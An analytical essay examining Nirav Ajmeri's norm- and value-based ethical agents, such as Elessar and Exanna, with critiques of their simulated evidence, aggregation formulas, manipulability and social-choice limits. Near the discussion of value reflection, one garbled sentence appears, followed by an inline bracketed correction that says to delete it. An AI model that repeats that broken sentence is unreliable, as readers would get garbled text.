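# Limits and open problems of Nirav Ajmeri's norm-based approach to ethical agents

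## What is Ajmeri's approach, and what do its authors say is unsolved?

Nirav Ajmeri is a Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bristol. He studies intelligent agents and multiagent systems, with an emphasis on ethics, privacy and cybersecurity. He and his coauthors, most often Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University and Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft University of Technology, design software agents that act for one person while considering everyone else their actions affect.

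An agent here is a program with some freedom to choose what to do on its user's behalf. The examples in these papers are mostly small, everyday decisions. One agent decides whether a phone should ring during a meeting, and another decides who can see its user's location. The location example introduces nearly all the vocabulary.

### Frank, Grace and Harold

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes Frank, a high-school student who uses a location-sharing app called Gimli. The app can share his location publicly, with friends, with whoever is with him, or with specific people. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her updated on his location whenever he is away from home.

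That promise is a social norm, a shared expectation about how members of a society should act. The authors represent each norm with four parts: a subject who owes something (Frank), an object to whom he owes it (Grace), an antecedent that brings the norm into force (Frank is away from home) and a consequent that satisfies or violates it (Grace knows where he is). A commitment requires the subject to bring about the consequent, while a prohibition forbids the subject from doing so.

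Frank also has values, the broad things a person cares about. The four relevant to Gimli are pleasure, social recognition, privacy and security. A value preference is how Frank ranks one value against another, and it holds only in a given context, such as a particular place, company or activity. When Frank travels to Yale for a maths Olympiad, he ranks pleasure and recognition above privacy. Sharing his whereabouts with everyone keeps his promise to Grace and serves both of those values, but it somewhat reduces his privacy and security. Sharing only with friends also keeps the promise, with less recognition and more privacy.

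Then Frank visits Times Square and meets his uncle Harold, who values his privacy highly and forbids Frank to share Harold's location publicly. Since they are together, any post about Frank's location would also reveal Harold's. Gimli therefore tells only Grace. Although the app on Frank's phone works for Frank, Harold is also a stakeholder, meaning anyone affected by an agent's action.

A sanction is a positive or negative reaction to behaviour. An example would be Grace scolding Frank if he went silent for a day. In some of the later systems, an agent also sanctions itself, as a stand-in for guilt. A sociotechnical system is made up of people and organisations, along with the software agents and resources that act for them. Here, it includes Frank, Grace and Harold, their apps, their phones and the location data passing between them.

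### Why following norms is a weak standard

The Elessar paper's central claim is that "norm compliance is a weak standard for ethicality". The authors argue that an action that satisfies every applicable norm is legitimate but can still be unjust.

Frank's trip to Yale supports the weaker claim that norms can leave a choice open. Sharing publicly and sharing only with friends both keep his promise to Grace, so something other than the promise has to determine which is better. The stronger claim is that an agent has to look beyond norms to the values of everyone affected when two norms conflict, when a norm conflicts with the user's values, or when the user's values conflict with those of other people nearby. The agent may then break a norm, since Elessar does not enforce compliance.

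The story of Frank and Harold illustrates the weighing better than the norm-breaking, because nobody in it breaks a norm. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives a clearer example of norm-breaking, in which a physician discloses a patient's private data to save the patient's life and earns approval for it.

Fairness is a stronger standard than compliance, and Elessar takes it from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's maximin rule favours the option whose worst-off person does best. A utilitarian rule, which maximises total benefit, could leave Harold badly exposed if enough other people enjoyed Frank's post.

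The stronger standard requires an agent to know more than which norms exist and whether they apply right now. Because it may override norms, the agent also needs to know which values are at stake, how strongly each person holds them in this context and how far each possible action serves them, and it needs a way to combine all of that into one decision. Elessar explicitly leaves one part of this, working out the context from a phone's sensors, outside its scope. It also notes that ethical agents' consideration for others may let unethical agents exploit them. It regards this as partly unavoidable and suggests sanctions and guilt as remedies for future study.

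### The systems in order

Ajmeri's work began with privacy in *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017), which gave developers a step-by-step method for building agents that respect it. The example is a phone ringer that must consider the caller, the person called and everyone in earshot. In *Poros* (Ajmeri and colleagues, 2018), an agent that breaks a norm reveals the circumstances so that other agents can work out whether they would have done the same. *Elessar* (2020) added values and fairness, combining users' value preferences to choose an action.

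A parallel line of work studied where norms come from. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), simulated vehicles developed their own rules for a road junction. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), agents evolved written rules by explaining their violations to each other. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes Exanna, a framework in which agents use values both to decide whether to break a norm and to justify breaking it. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes RAWL·E, which rewards learning agents for improving the position of the worst-off.

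Later papers close some of the gaps left by earlier ones. Poros agents always disclosed their circumstances. Its authors recognised this as a privacy threat but left it for later work. Exanna agents withhold private details that bear on neither party's values. Agrawal and colleagues listed values and fairness as still to be added to norm emergence, and RAWL·E adds fairness. Woodgate and colleagues justify their contribution partly by noting that Elessar's agents make ethical decisions but do not learn.

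Still, none of these systems yet combines individual value preferences, fairness and learning. Elessar has individual value preferences and a fairness rule but does not learn. RAWL·E has fairness and learning, but it uses a single measure of well-being for each agent, whereas Elessar distinguishes privacy from pleasure.

### The 2020 agenda: six questions

Besides building systems, the group has twice set out what it thinks the field still has to do. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that research on AI ethics concentrates on single decision-makers, such as a car facing a trolley problem or an algorithm producing a biased score, and mostly omits the society around them. They propose designing the whole sociotechnical system and ask six questions about how to do so.

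The question of *representation* is what language could describe such a system and its agents. The language would have to express norms, values, timing, the relative strength of norms, and the contexts that change the consequences of a violation. The question of *decision making* is how an individual agent should act when it has to consider its user's value preferences, other people's, and the aims of the system as a whole.

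*Verification* means trying to prove in advance that a design respects a stated ethical stance, such as an egalitarian one that keeps disparities between people small. A checking tool might show that a phone ringer always puts safety above privacy. Verification is difficult because people are autonomous and can violate any norm, so a proof cannot assume that they comply. *Simulation* addresses the same question by letting stakeholders watch how a design behaves when particular kinds of people use it.

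The authors think that asking people about their values, for example in a survey, is likely to be futile, because answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas do not predict what the same people do in real ones. Elessar, presented at the same conference, drew its users' preferences from a survey. The authors say an agent should instead learn values from what people do, what they approve of and what others sanction. This is still hard because preferences change with context. In the authors' example, Charlie is visually impaired and ranks safety above privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When his trusted friend Dave is with him, he no longer has a reason to give up privacy. Because preferences can change with each place and companion, an agent has many to learn even if a person has only a few values.

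The last question is how stakeholders with similar values but conflicting requirements can negotiate a design they all accept. Each offer would be a specification of the whole system, and each party would judge it by how it affects the values that party prefers.

### The 2026 agenda: value-norm equilibrium

Six years later, after a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, a group of seven took up the subject again in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026). Their goal is value-norm equilibrium, a state in which a system's norms and its members' values agree, so people can comply with the norms and act on their values at the same time. They say near-equilibrium can be enough, and they allow that some disobedience may even be desirable.

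The authors also do not expect alignment to last, because members come and go, preferences change and new technologies or regulations arrive. An organisation can respond by revising its norms. Its members can engage in what the authors call value reflection, in which they reconsider how they rank their values or notice a preference they had been unaware of. The paper sets out six challenges, and its examples of misalignment come mostly from the pandemic.

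The authors first want a *common representation* of norms and values. An organisation can write down a mask norm as a rule, but an observer usually has to infer how much a passenger cares about health from the passenger's behaviour. This problem repeats the representation question of 2020 and includes part of the learning question.

*Alignment metrics* would measure the mismatch. Existing measures tend to count compliance, so they can't distinguish train passengers who wear masks because they care about each other from those who fear a fine. An average can also hide a minority, such as a lung patient whose colleagues don't wear masks. The hope in 2020 was to verify a design against people's values before anyone used it, whereas the 2026 authors want to keep measuring alignment while people use the system.

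*Tipping points* concern how much misalignment a system can bear, and for how long, before its norms or its members' values change. If most passengers ignore a strict mask norm, the system may be near the threshold at which a shift in values forces the organisation to change the rule. At the opposite threshold, people take up a norm so readily that it changes what they value. Nobody has formalised either threshold. The authors propose simulation as one way to estimate them, so the earlier question about simulation applies here too.

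The challenge of *timescales* has no clear precursor in the earlier agenda. Environments, norms and values change at different speeds. A norm can change more slowly than its environment, as when a vaccination requirement remains in force after a pandemic ends. If norms change too quickly, people cannot coordinate.

*Value-driven norm revision* would give organisations a procedure for changing their rules when they clash with members' values. At present, the authors say, revision mechanisms often respond only to effectiveness or compliance. If members' values conflict with mandatory vaccination, for example, the organisation would trace the misalignment to that norm, generate alternatives with different conditions or sanctions, and choose among them by a process that is fair and hard to manipulate. This again involves negotiation and decision making, but the organisation now has to weigh the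 conflicting values, whereas in 2020 the single agent did.

Finally, the authors envisage agents that prompt *value reflection*. A person who accepts a vaccine despite religious principles against it has acted inconsistently with their own values, and may want to think about which value comes first. The envisaged agents would notice repeated conflicts of this kind and ask the person about them. This makes the learning problem of 2020 harder, because the values an agent is trying to learn may be changing as it learns them, partly under pressure from the norms.

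This last challenge seems to me-free observers and participants alike the most delicate.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

Value reflection is also the most delicate of the six, because a system can reach equilibrium either by refining its norms or, as Ajmeri and colleagues write, by "influencing the values of its member actors". If a norm has changed people's values to match it, their agreement is no evidence that the norm was a good one. Ajmeri and colleagues recognize this danger and ask for reflection that is transparent, keeps humans involved and does not undermine autonomy or pluralism, but they do not offer a test for telling a considered change of mind from giving in. The Elessar paper's point about compliance seems to apply here too, since a society can be in equilibrium and still be unfair to someone.

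The systems built between the two agendas offer partial answers to the 2020 questions, especially on decision making. Many of those questions return in the later agenda. Both agendas appeared in conference tracks for speculative ideas, where the purpose is to pose problems, so the repetition should not be read as a record of failure.

This work still has four limits. First, the evidence for these systems comes largely from simulation, apart from the study in which 30 students built phone ringers with Arnor or a rival method. Second, designers set many of the simulations' values, contexts and payoffs by hand. Third, any rule that turns many people's preferences into one action will disappoint some of them. Fourth, an agent that learns keeps changing after its designers have finished with it, and the norms it follows may change too.

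## What can simulated societies with hand-set values show?

The main evidence for Elessar comes from a simulated society whose members all use Gimli, a location-sharing app. The members are software agents shaped by real people's answers.

### The Elessar experiment

Ajmeri and colleagues began with a survey of 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students rated how comfortable they were sharing personal information online, and the researchers used the ratings to sort them into three groups, the cautious, the casual and the conscientious. Conscientious people decide case by case. The students then chose whether to share their location with everyone, with friends, with companions or with no one in a range of situations. The situations covered eight settings, including presenting a conference paper, hiking at night, being stuck in a hurricane and visiting a drug rehabilitation centre,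 either alone or with various kinds of company. The students went through the situations twice, and the second time the researchers told them which values each choice would promote or demote.

Each of the 580 simulated agents took its preferences from one student's answers. The agents belonged to a network of family, friends and co-workers. At every step, an agent moved at random to another of the eight places and picked a sharing policy, which affected its user and any companions. Each simulation ran for 2,000 steps, and the researchers repeated it three times.

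They compared four ways of picking the policy. An Elessar agent weighed the value preferences of everyone involved. A second kind of agent considered only its own user, which the authors say is how social networking sites handle location today. A conservative agent picked the most restrictive candidate policy, and a majority agent picked the most common one.

The researchers scored the results on three measures based on utility, a number for how well an outcome suits a person. Higher is better on all three. Social experience is the average utility across the society. Worst individual experience is the lowest utility anyone gets from an interaction. Fairness is one divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents over a period.

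| Strategy | Social experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| User only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's average outcome is only about 2% higher than majority choice's. The worst-off person gains more, with an outcome about half as bad as under majority choice. The fairness scores correspond to a gap between the best-off and worst-off people of roughly 3.6 units under Elessar and 4.1 under majority choice. The conservative strategy did worst on all three measures, presumably because hiding everyone's location hurts people who want to be found, as some do in a hurricane.

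The researchers then repeated the experiment in societies made up mostly of agents who were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Elessar had the best worst-case outcome and the highest fairness in all three, but majority choice gave a slightly better social experience in the casual society (1.387 against 1.383). (The paper's closing discussion places this exception in the cautious society, but its results table has Elessar ahead there, by 1.253 to 1.200.) The exception makes sense because when most people are happy to share, following the majority suits nearly everyone, and protecting the few who mind leaves the others slightly worse off.

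### Where the numbers come from

Ajmeri and colleagues name three threats to the validity of these results and a mitigation for each. Simulation may be a poor way to evaluate such agents, so they based their simulations on data from users. People may experience a situation differently in life than in a survey, so they wrote immersive scenarios. The students may not represent a wider population, and no survey can cover every context, so they simulated societies with different mixes of attitudes.

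These steps are sensible, but a more basic problem remains. The students chose sharing policies, and the researchers turned those choices into utilities. For example, one student preferred to share with no one when at a conference with co-workers. The researchers gave that outcome a privacy utility of 1 and sharing with companions a utility of 0.5, but the student's choice doesn't imply that the second outcome is exactly half as good as the first. For the same student, privacy has a utility of 2 when the student visits a bar alone with a fake ID.

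An Elessar agent uses these preset numbers to choose a policy, and the researchers use the same numbers to score that policy. Elessar's formula also penalises both a large total shortfall and a large shortfall on any single value, which is close to what the average and worst-case scores measure. It would therefore be surprising if the agent scored badly.

The comparison is still informative, because all four strategies work from the same preferences and nobody could have known the size of the differences beforehand. Elessar could also score worse than another strategy, as it did on one measure in the casual society. But the conclusion that Elessar treats the worst-off better than the three alternatives depends on the numbers capturing what people care about, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether they do. Researchers could test this dependence with little effort by letting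 agents choose with one set of numbers and scoring them with another, to see how quickly Elessar's advantage disappears as the agents' information about people's preferences becomes less accurate.

The number of agents can also mislead. The 580 agents take their preferences from only 58 students, an average of ten agents per student. Adding more copies would make the averages less noisy, but it wouldn't add any new human preferences. The societies with different majorities have the same weakness because they use the same survey. Changing the proportions of cautious and casual students can't show how the system would treat someone hiding from a violent former partner, unless one of the 58 answered as such a person would.

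For similar reasons, the significance tests add little. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 for Elessar's advantages. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the strategies were equally good. A low value gives some protection against being misled by a small sample in a trial with people, but researchers can add steps and runs to a simulation at will, so almost any real difference, however trivial, will eventually become significant. No test on simulated data can show whether a difference of 0.03 in average utility would matter to a user.

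### Masks and justifications

Exanna's simulation relies even more on its designers, because it isn't based on a survey. Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents moving between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Each agent decided whether to wear a mask and justified its decision to any agent it met. A justification might be that there was no risk of infection and that the agent was only meeting a colleague. The other agent added this information to its own beliefs, worked out what it would have done in the same position, and accepted the justification if the two actions matched.

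The researchers set the payoffs. For example, an agent gained 0.5 for wearing a mask in the hospital and lost 0.5 for wearing one in the park. Half the agents gave all their weight to health, and the other half gave all of it to freedom, meaning acting on their own preference about masks. So no agent had to weigh health against freedom in its own values, although value preferences are meant to settle that kind of conflict.

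The researchers compared three societies over ten runs of 30,000 steps. In the first, agents shared everything they knew. In the second, they shared the rules behind their decisions. In the third, Exanna agents also shared their rules but left out private details that were irrelevant to both parties' values. Observers accepted 60% of justifications in the Exanna society and 58% in each of the others. Social experience, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70 in the Exanna society, 0.59 in the first and 0.62 in the second.

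Exanna agents also withheld a quarter of their private information. Agents that share everything withhold none by definition, and those that shared rules withheld almost none. The paper reports an effect size of 11,896 for the difference between Exanna and rule-sharing, on a measure where 0.8 counts as large. The figure is so big because the rule-sharing society hardly varied from run to run, and it is of very little use for estimating how much privacy a person would gain.

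Social experience rose noticeably even though observers accepted only slightly more justifications. Tzeng and colleagues report that Exanna agents at first received more negative sanctions than agents in the other societies, and then learned to deviate from their own goals. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from agents giving in, rather than from observers finding their reasons more convincing. In the paper's own example, Bella dislikes masks because they give her eczema, and she would rather not mention her skin condition at work. If a colleague rejected her shorter explanation, an agent that had learned to give in might have her wear the mask, which would count as a resolved conflict even if Bella didn't consider it resolved.

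The authors acknowledge several simplifications. The simulation has only two values, while real situations may involve many intertwined ones. The number of possible states could also grow very quickly as contexts become more detailed. Five kinds of place, four relationships, two levels of risk, two mask preferences and two types of observer already make 160 combinations, and ten more yes-or-no features would take the total past 160,000.

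The agents can also identify each other's types, which reveals their values. This may be the most important simplification, because an Exanna agent decides what to withhold based on the observer's values, which it would first have to learn outside the simulation.

### Asking people and watching them

Elessar uses a survey to find out, although the 2020 agenda, which has three of the same authors, raises doubts about surveys.

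The conflict is milder than it seems because Elessar's survey asked students what they would do in particular situations, which is easier to answer than whether they prefer privacy to pleasure in general. Ajmeri and colleagues also cite earlier research that predicted people's privacy preferences from a few of their decisions. But a student imagining a visit to a rehabilitation centre is still making a hypothetical choice, so Murukannaiah and colleagues' objection also applies to Elessar's data.

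The agenda's alternative, learning values from behaviour, is also hard because one action can serve several values. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who installs solar panels, who may be motivated by sustainability, saving money, both or neither. They studied a Dutch consultation on energy policy in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options, and many explained their choices in writing. Estimates of people's values that combined the explanations with the choices matched human judgements 2.64 times as often as estimates from the choices alone.

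Those human judgements were inconsistent, however. Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both judged, so it's hard to say what an agent's estimate should be checked against.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine what the person wants. They model behaviour as π = p(R), where both p and R are unknown. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R. A trivial example is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour.

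Suppose Frank posts his location publicly from Yale. He may want recognition and be acting sensibly, or he may want privacy and consistently act against that want. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second possibility, because reversing both his wants (R) and the planner that turns them into actions (p) adds very little complexity and leaves his behaviour unchanged, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational Frank is, because his behaviour alone can't establish it.

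People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so this is no reason to give up on learning values. But some hand-setting remains, because designers who no longer choose the weights on Frank's values must still choose a theory of how he makes mistakes.

Inferring values from choices can work well with a suitable theory. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind choices in economic games "at fine resolution and with calibrated uncertainty". Games make this easier because the experimenter knows exactly what each choice pays and to whom, whereas nobody knows the payoffs of a post from Times Square.

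*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) studies a choice closer to everyday life, between train routes. It uses data from 388 Swiss travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The researchers assumed that these choices depended on three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single weighting of these values fitted 80.7% of the choices. Sorting the travellers into three groups, each with its own weighting, raised this to 84.5%. The group that favoured speed had more than its share of business travellers, and the group that favoured low cost had more shoppers.

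This is encouraging, since the method had no information about the purpose of the trips. But it assigns a weighting to each person, and the pattern may depend on the trip instead. Someone who pays for speed on a business journey may look for a cheap ticket to go shopping. Using named values also made the fit worse. A model with no values in it, trained only to predict choices, fitted 96.4% of them. The authors conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few easily understood values, which is roughly how Elessar and Exanna represent them.

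A method can also predict someone's choices well while getting their values wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learned from simulated firefighters and from simulated drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. It predicted which of two courses of action an agent would prefer at least 95% of the time. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred weights of about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights led to the same routes because faster roads also tended to use less fuel. An agent acting for this driver could choose wrongly only if a fast but wasteful route appeared.

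The most ambitious of these studies, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that learns the values of whole groups together with behaviour to suit them. On comparisons held back from training, the method reproduced about 97% of the preferences of 15 simulated firefighters and 91% of those of 28 simulated car users. The authors want to reduce the variation between runs and the number of questions that users must answer, and they leave values that change with context to future work. The lack of context-dependent values is a serious gap for Ajmeri's approach, because Frank's preferences at Yale are no guide to what his app should do when he is with Harold.

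Learning can now replace some of the hand-set weights, at least in simple settings. But in the train, driving and firefighting studies, researchers still supplied the list of values and assumed that people broadly agree on what each one means.

### The case for simulation, and what a field trial would add

Since values are this hard to learn, it is reasonable to preset them and study the rest of the problem first. A simulation can isolate a mechanism. Elessar could run the same agents through the same places and change only the decision strategy, whereas a real group of friends cannot repeat the same month with four different apps.

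Researchers can also use simulations for experiments that would be wrong to run on people. With real participants, finding the worst outcomes of an app that considers only its own user could mean revealing someone's visit to a rehabilitation centre against their wishes. Testing mask norms during a pandemic could mean letting people infect each other.

Simulation is also a good way to reject ideas. Elessar's agents receive everyone's preferences in exactly the form their formula needs. A method that treated people unfairly even under those conditions would be unlikely to treat them fairly using a phone's estimates of what its user wants. Success under the same conditions is much weaker evidence, because the method may still fail when it relies on estimates.

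A field trial of Gimli would therefore have to test the simulation's assumptions. Researchers would need to check how often the app identified the context correctly, and whether its estimates of people's value preferences predicted their later choices. Users and their companions would have to rate the outcomes themselves, so that the score no longer came from the numbers the app used to make its decisions. Ratings from companions who had never installed Gimli would be especially important, because Elessar is supposed to protect people like Harold.

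The trial should assign whole groups of friends, rather than individuals, to the different strategies, because one person's app affects everyone nearby. It would need many more than 58 participants, with more varied lives, to support reliable conclusions about the worst-off. It should also record real sanctions, such as complaints, quarrels and users overriding the app. In a trial of Exanna, researchers would have to ask observers whether a justification had persuaded them, and ask users whether they had changed their minds about the mask or had just got tired of arguing.

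## Can one rule combine many people's preferences fairly?

Even an agent that knew exactly what everyone around it valued would have to combine those preferences to choose one action. Elessar does this by adapting VIKOR, an existing method for choosing between options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. VIKOR ranks options by how close they come to an ideal option with the best score on every criterion.

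### How Elessar chooses

Ajmeri and colleagues demonstrate the method on the moment when Frank is in Times Square with Harold. Gimli can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace. Each option has a utility for each person's four values, and each value has a weight for how much that person cares about it. Four of the eight values have the same utility under every option, so they can't affect the choice. The other four are:

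| | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grace only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The agent first works out a regret for each value, meaning how far an option falls short of the best available option on that value:

regret = weight × (best utility − actual utility) / (best utility − worst utility)

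An option that is the worst of the three on some value therefore has a regret equal to that value's full weight. Sharing with everyone is the worst option for Harold's privacy, so its regret on that value is 4. Its only other regret is 0.5, for Frank's security.

The agent then calculates three scores for each option, and lower is better on all of them. S is the sum of the regrets. R is the largest single regret. Q mixes the two, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

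Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The parameter k sets how much S counts relative to R. With k at 0.5, the results are:

| Option | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling only Grace has a slightly higher total regret than telling everyone, because Frank loses out on three values. But its largest single regret is half as large as that of telling everyone, so the rule selects it.

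Telling only Grace wins if k is below 0.75, and telling everyone wins if k is higher. That is a fairly wide margin, although Ajmeri and colleagues give no method for choosing k. The paper does not include this calculation or the other recalculations below, but they use only its numbers.

A smaller change in another parameter, a threshold called h, could alter the agent's choice. If the best option leads on Q by less than h and is not the best on both S and R, the agent may pick any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33 and is not the best on S, so with h at 0.4 the agent could share the location with everyone. Ajmeri and colleagues say that h reflects the user's attitude to risk, but in the Times Square example Harold bears most of the risk.

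### The worst value and the worst-off person

Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst-case individual regret and say that minimising it secures fairness. But the formula takes the largest regret on any single value, and a person has several values. Adding up each person's weighted utilities gives a different picture:

| Option | Frank | Harold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
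| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Grace only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

If the agent tells only Grace, the worst-off person is Frank, with 0.5. Under either other option, it is Harold, with 1.5. A maximin rule applied to people would therefore reject the option that Elessar chooses, while a utilitarian rule that maximised the total would accept it. This is awkward for a method that its authors present as a Rawlsian alternative to utilitarianism.

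Comparing regrets instead of utilities gives the same result. Frank's regrets add up to 5 if the agent tells only Grace, while Harold's add up to 4 if it tells everyone. R doesn't reflect this difference because Frank's loss is spread over three values, and R includes only the largest part.

The result also depends on how finely the designers divide people's values. Suppose they had treated pleasure and recognition as a single value, enjoyment, with a weight of 4. Frank's preferences would be the same, but R would now be 4 for all three options. The choice would then depend only on S, and the agent would tell everyone.

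This is consistent with the simulation, where the worst-off did better under Elessar than under three other strategies. None of those three was maximin, which chooses the option with the highest utility for the worst-off person, so the simulation could not show how far Elessar falls short of it. The difference between Elessar and maximin may also matter less in the simulation than in Times Square. In the utilities that Ajmeri and colleagues list for one student, no situation involves more than two of the four values, so that student's largest single loss is closer to the total loss. Running maximin alongside the other strategies would show how large the difference is.

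Another reading of the example is that the fault may lie with maximin, or with numbers that overstate how bad Frank's afternoon would be. Most people would probably agree with Elessar that Frank should not broadcast his uncle's whereabouts against his uncle's wishes, even if that makes Frank's afternoon duller.

### Comparing one person's numbers with another's

All these sums assume that a unit of Frank's utility is worth the same as a unit of Harold's. Economists have long doubted that anyone can establish this. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

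The assumption affects the outcome in the Times Square example. If Harold had written all his weights at a third of their size, privacy would still count four times as much as anything else. He would make the same choices for himself, but Elessar would share his location with everyone.

Elessar asks for ratings on a fixed scale, which gives everyone the same maximum. The ratings therefore don't measure how much one person cares compared with another. Someone who finds publicity mildly annoying, and cares about little else, may give privacy the same top rating as someone hiding from a stalker. A shared maximum is still reasonable for many purposes, and voting uses a similar convention.

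The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a middle position in 1970, in which people can make rough comparisons without exact ones. For example, it is hard to deny that the person with the stalker has more at stake than Frank has in his post. On this view, designers could vary how much one person's preferences count relative to another's, within a plausible range, and check whether the decision changes. Telling only Grace wins as long as Harold's weights count at more than three-quarters of their stated size. Between half and three-quarters it ties with telling everyone, and below half it loses. An agent that found its decision this sensitive could ask Frank before posting anything.

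### Exaggeration pays

Frank could also get his way by lying. If he reports a weight of 5 on pleasure instead of his true 2, telling only Grace has an S of 8 and an R of 5. Telling everyone still has an S of 4.5 and an R of 4, so telling everyone is now best on both scores and wins outright. Any reported weight above 4 has this effect.

Harold can exaggerate too. If he raises his weight on privacy from 4 to 6, telling only Grace wins again. But then the result depends on who exaggerates more. Harold also needs a way to give Frank's app his weights, which a stakeholder who has never heard of Gimli doesn't have.

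Giving each person a fixed number of points to divide among their values would not solve the problem. R depends only on the largest regret, so people can gain by concentrating their points on one value. Frank's weights in the example add up to 6. If he must keep to that total, he can put 5 points on pleasure and 1 on recognition, and telling everyone wins again with Harold's weights unchanged.

A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and has at least three possible outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by voting dishonestly. Gibbard's version covers numerical ratings as well as rankings.

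The theorem shows that people can benefit from lying, but not that they will often know when to lie or bother to do it. Frank would need to know roughly what Harold's weights were, and having to see Harold again at family gatherings might deter him. The sanctions and guilt that Ajmeri and colleagues suggest as defences against exploitation may work well among relatives. They are less promising among strangers, because someone has to notice the offence before they can sanction it, and an inflated weight looks like a strong preference. Learning weights from behaviour would make lying harder, since Frank would have to behave as if his false weights were real, but it would bring back the difficulty of inferring values from what people do.

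### What social choice theory rules out

These problems belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In the field's best-known theorem, published in 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The method should produce a consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are. It should rank one option above another if everyone does. It should not let one person dictate the result. And its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

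Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a consistent ranking. Three people might disagree about whether to share a group photo with everyone, friends, or family. The first person ranks the options in that order. The second ranks friends first, then family, then everyone, and the third ranks family first, then everyone, then friends. Each person's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer everyone to friends, friends to family, and family to everyone.

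Elessar can't produce such a cycle because it gives each option a number, and numbers always have an order. Ajmeri and colleagues also assume that no individual has cyclic preferences, such as ranking pleasure above privacy, privacy above security and security above pleasure in the same context, and they leave such preferences to future work. That work would need more than better weights, because if one weight is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the third can't be larger than the first.

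Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to Elessar, which uses ratings rather than rankings. But Sen showed that ratings avoid the theorem's result only if they can be compared between people. To avoid that result, Elessar therefore relies on a comparison that Robbins thought impossible.

Elessar also has a weakness similar to the one Arrow's last condition rules out, because a developer could change what an agent does by adding an option that nobody wants. In the Times Square example, "common friends" has the worst Q of the three options, so the agent won't choose it. Yet if the designers delete that option, telling only Grace ties with telling everyone instead of winning. With two options left, each rescaled score can only be 0 or 1, so with k at 0.5 the options tie whenever S and R rank them differently.

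Perhaps an agent should treat Harold's prohibition as a right that holds however much Frank would enjoy posting. This gives the intuitive answer in Times Square and removes Frank's reason to exaggerate. But Sen's 1970 impossibility theorem shows that giving just two people the final say over one personal matter each can conflict with the principle that a group should not choose one option when everyone prefers another. Rights would also settle fewer cases than they seem to, because Frank could claim a right to say where he is.

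### Why maximin?

So far the question has been whether Elessar achieves maximin. It is a separate question whether it should try.

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024), in *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, list 21 ethical principles from research on AI and computer science, and the difficulties of each. The main complaint about maximin is that it can be too cautious. In an example they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one gamble offers a 70% chance of gaining £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30. Another offers equal chances of gaining or losing £10. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is better, even though the first gains £61 on average and the second gains nothing. They add that maximin makes more sense when the worst outcome would be catastrophic or when nobody knows how bad it could be.

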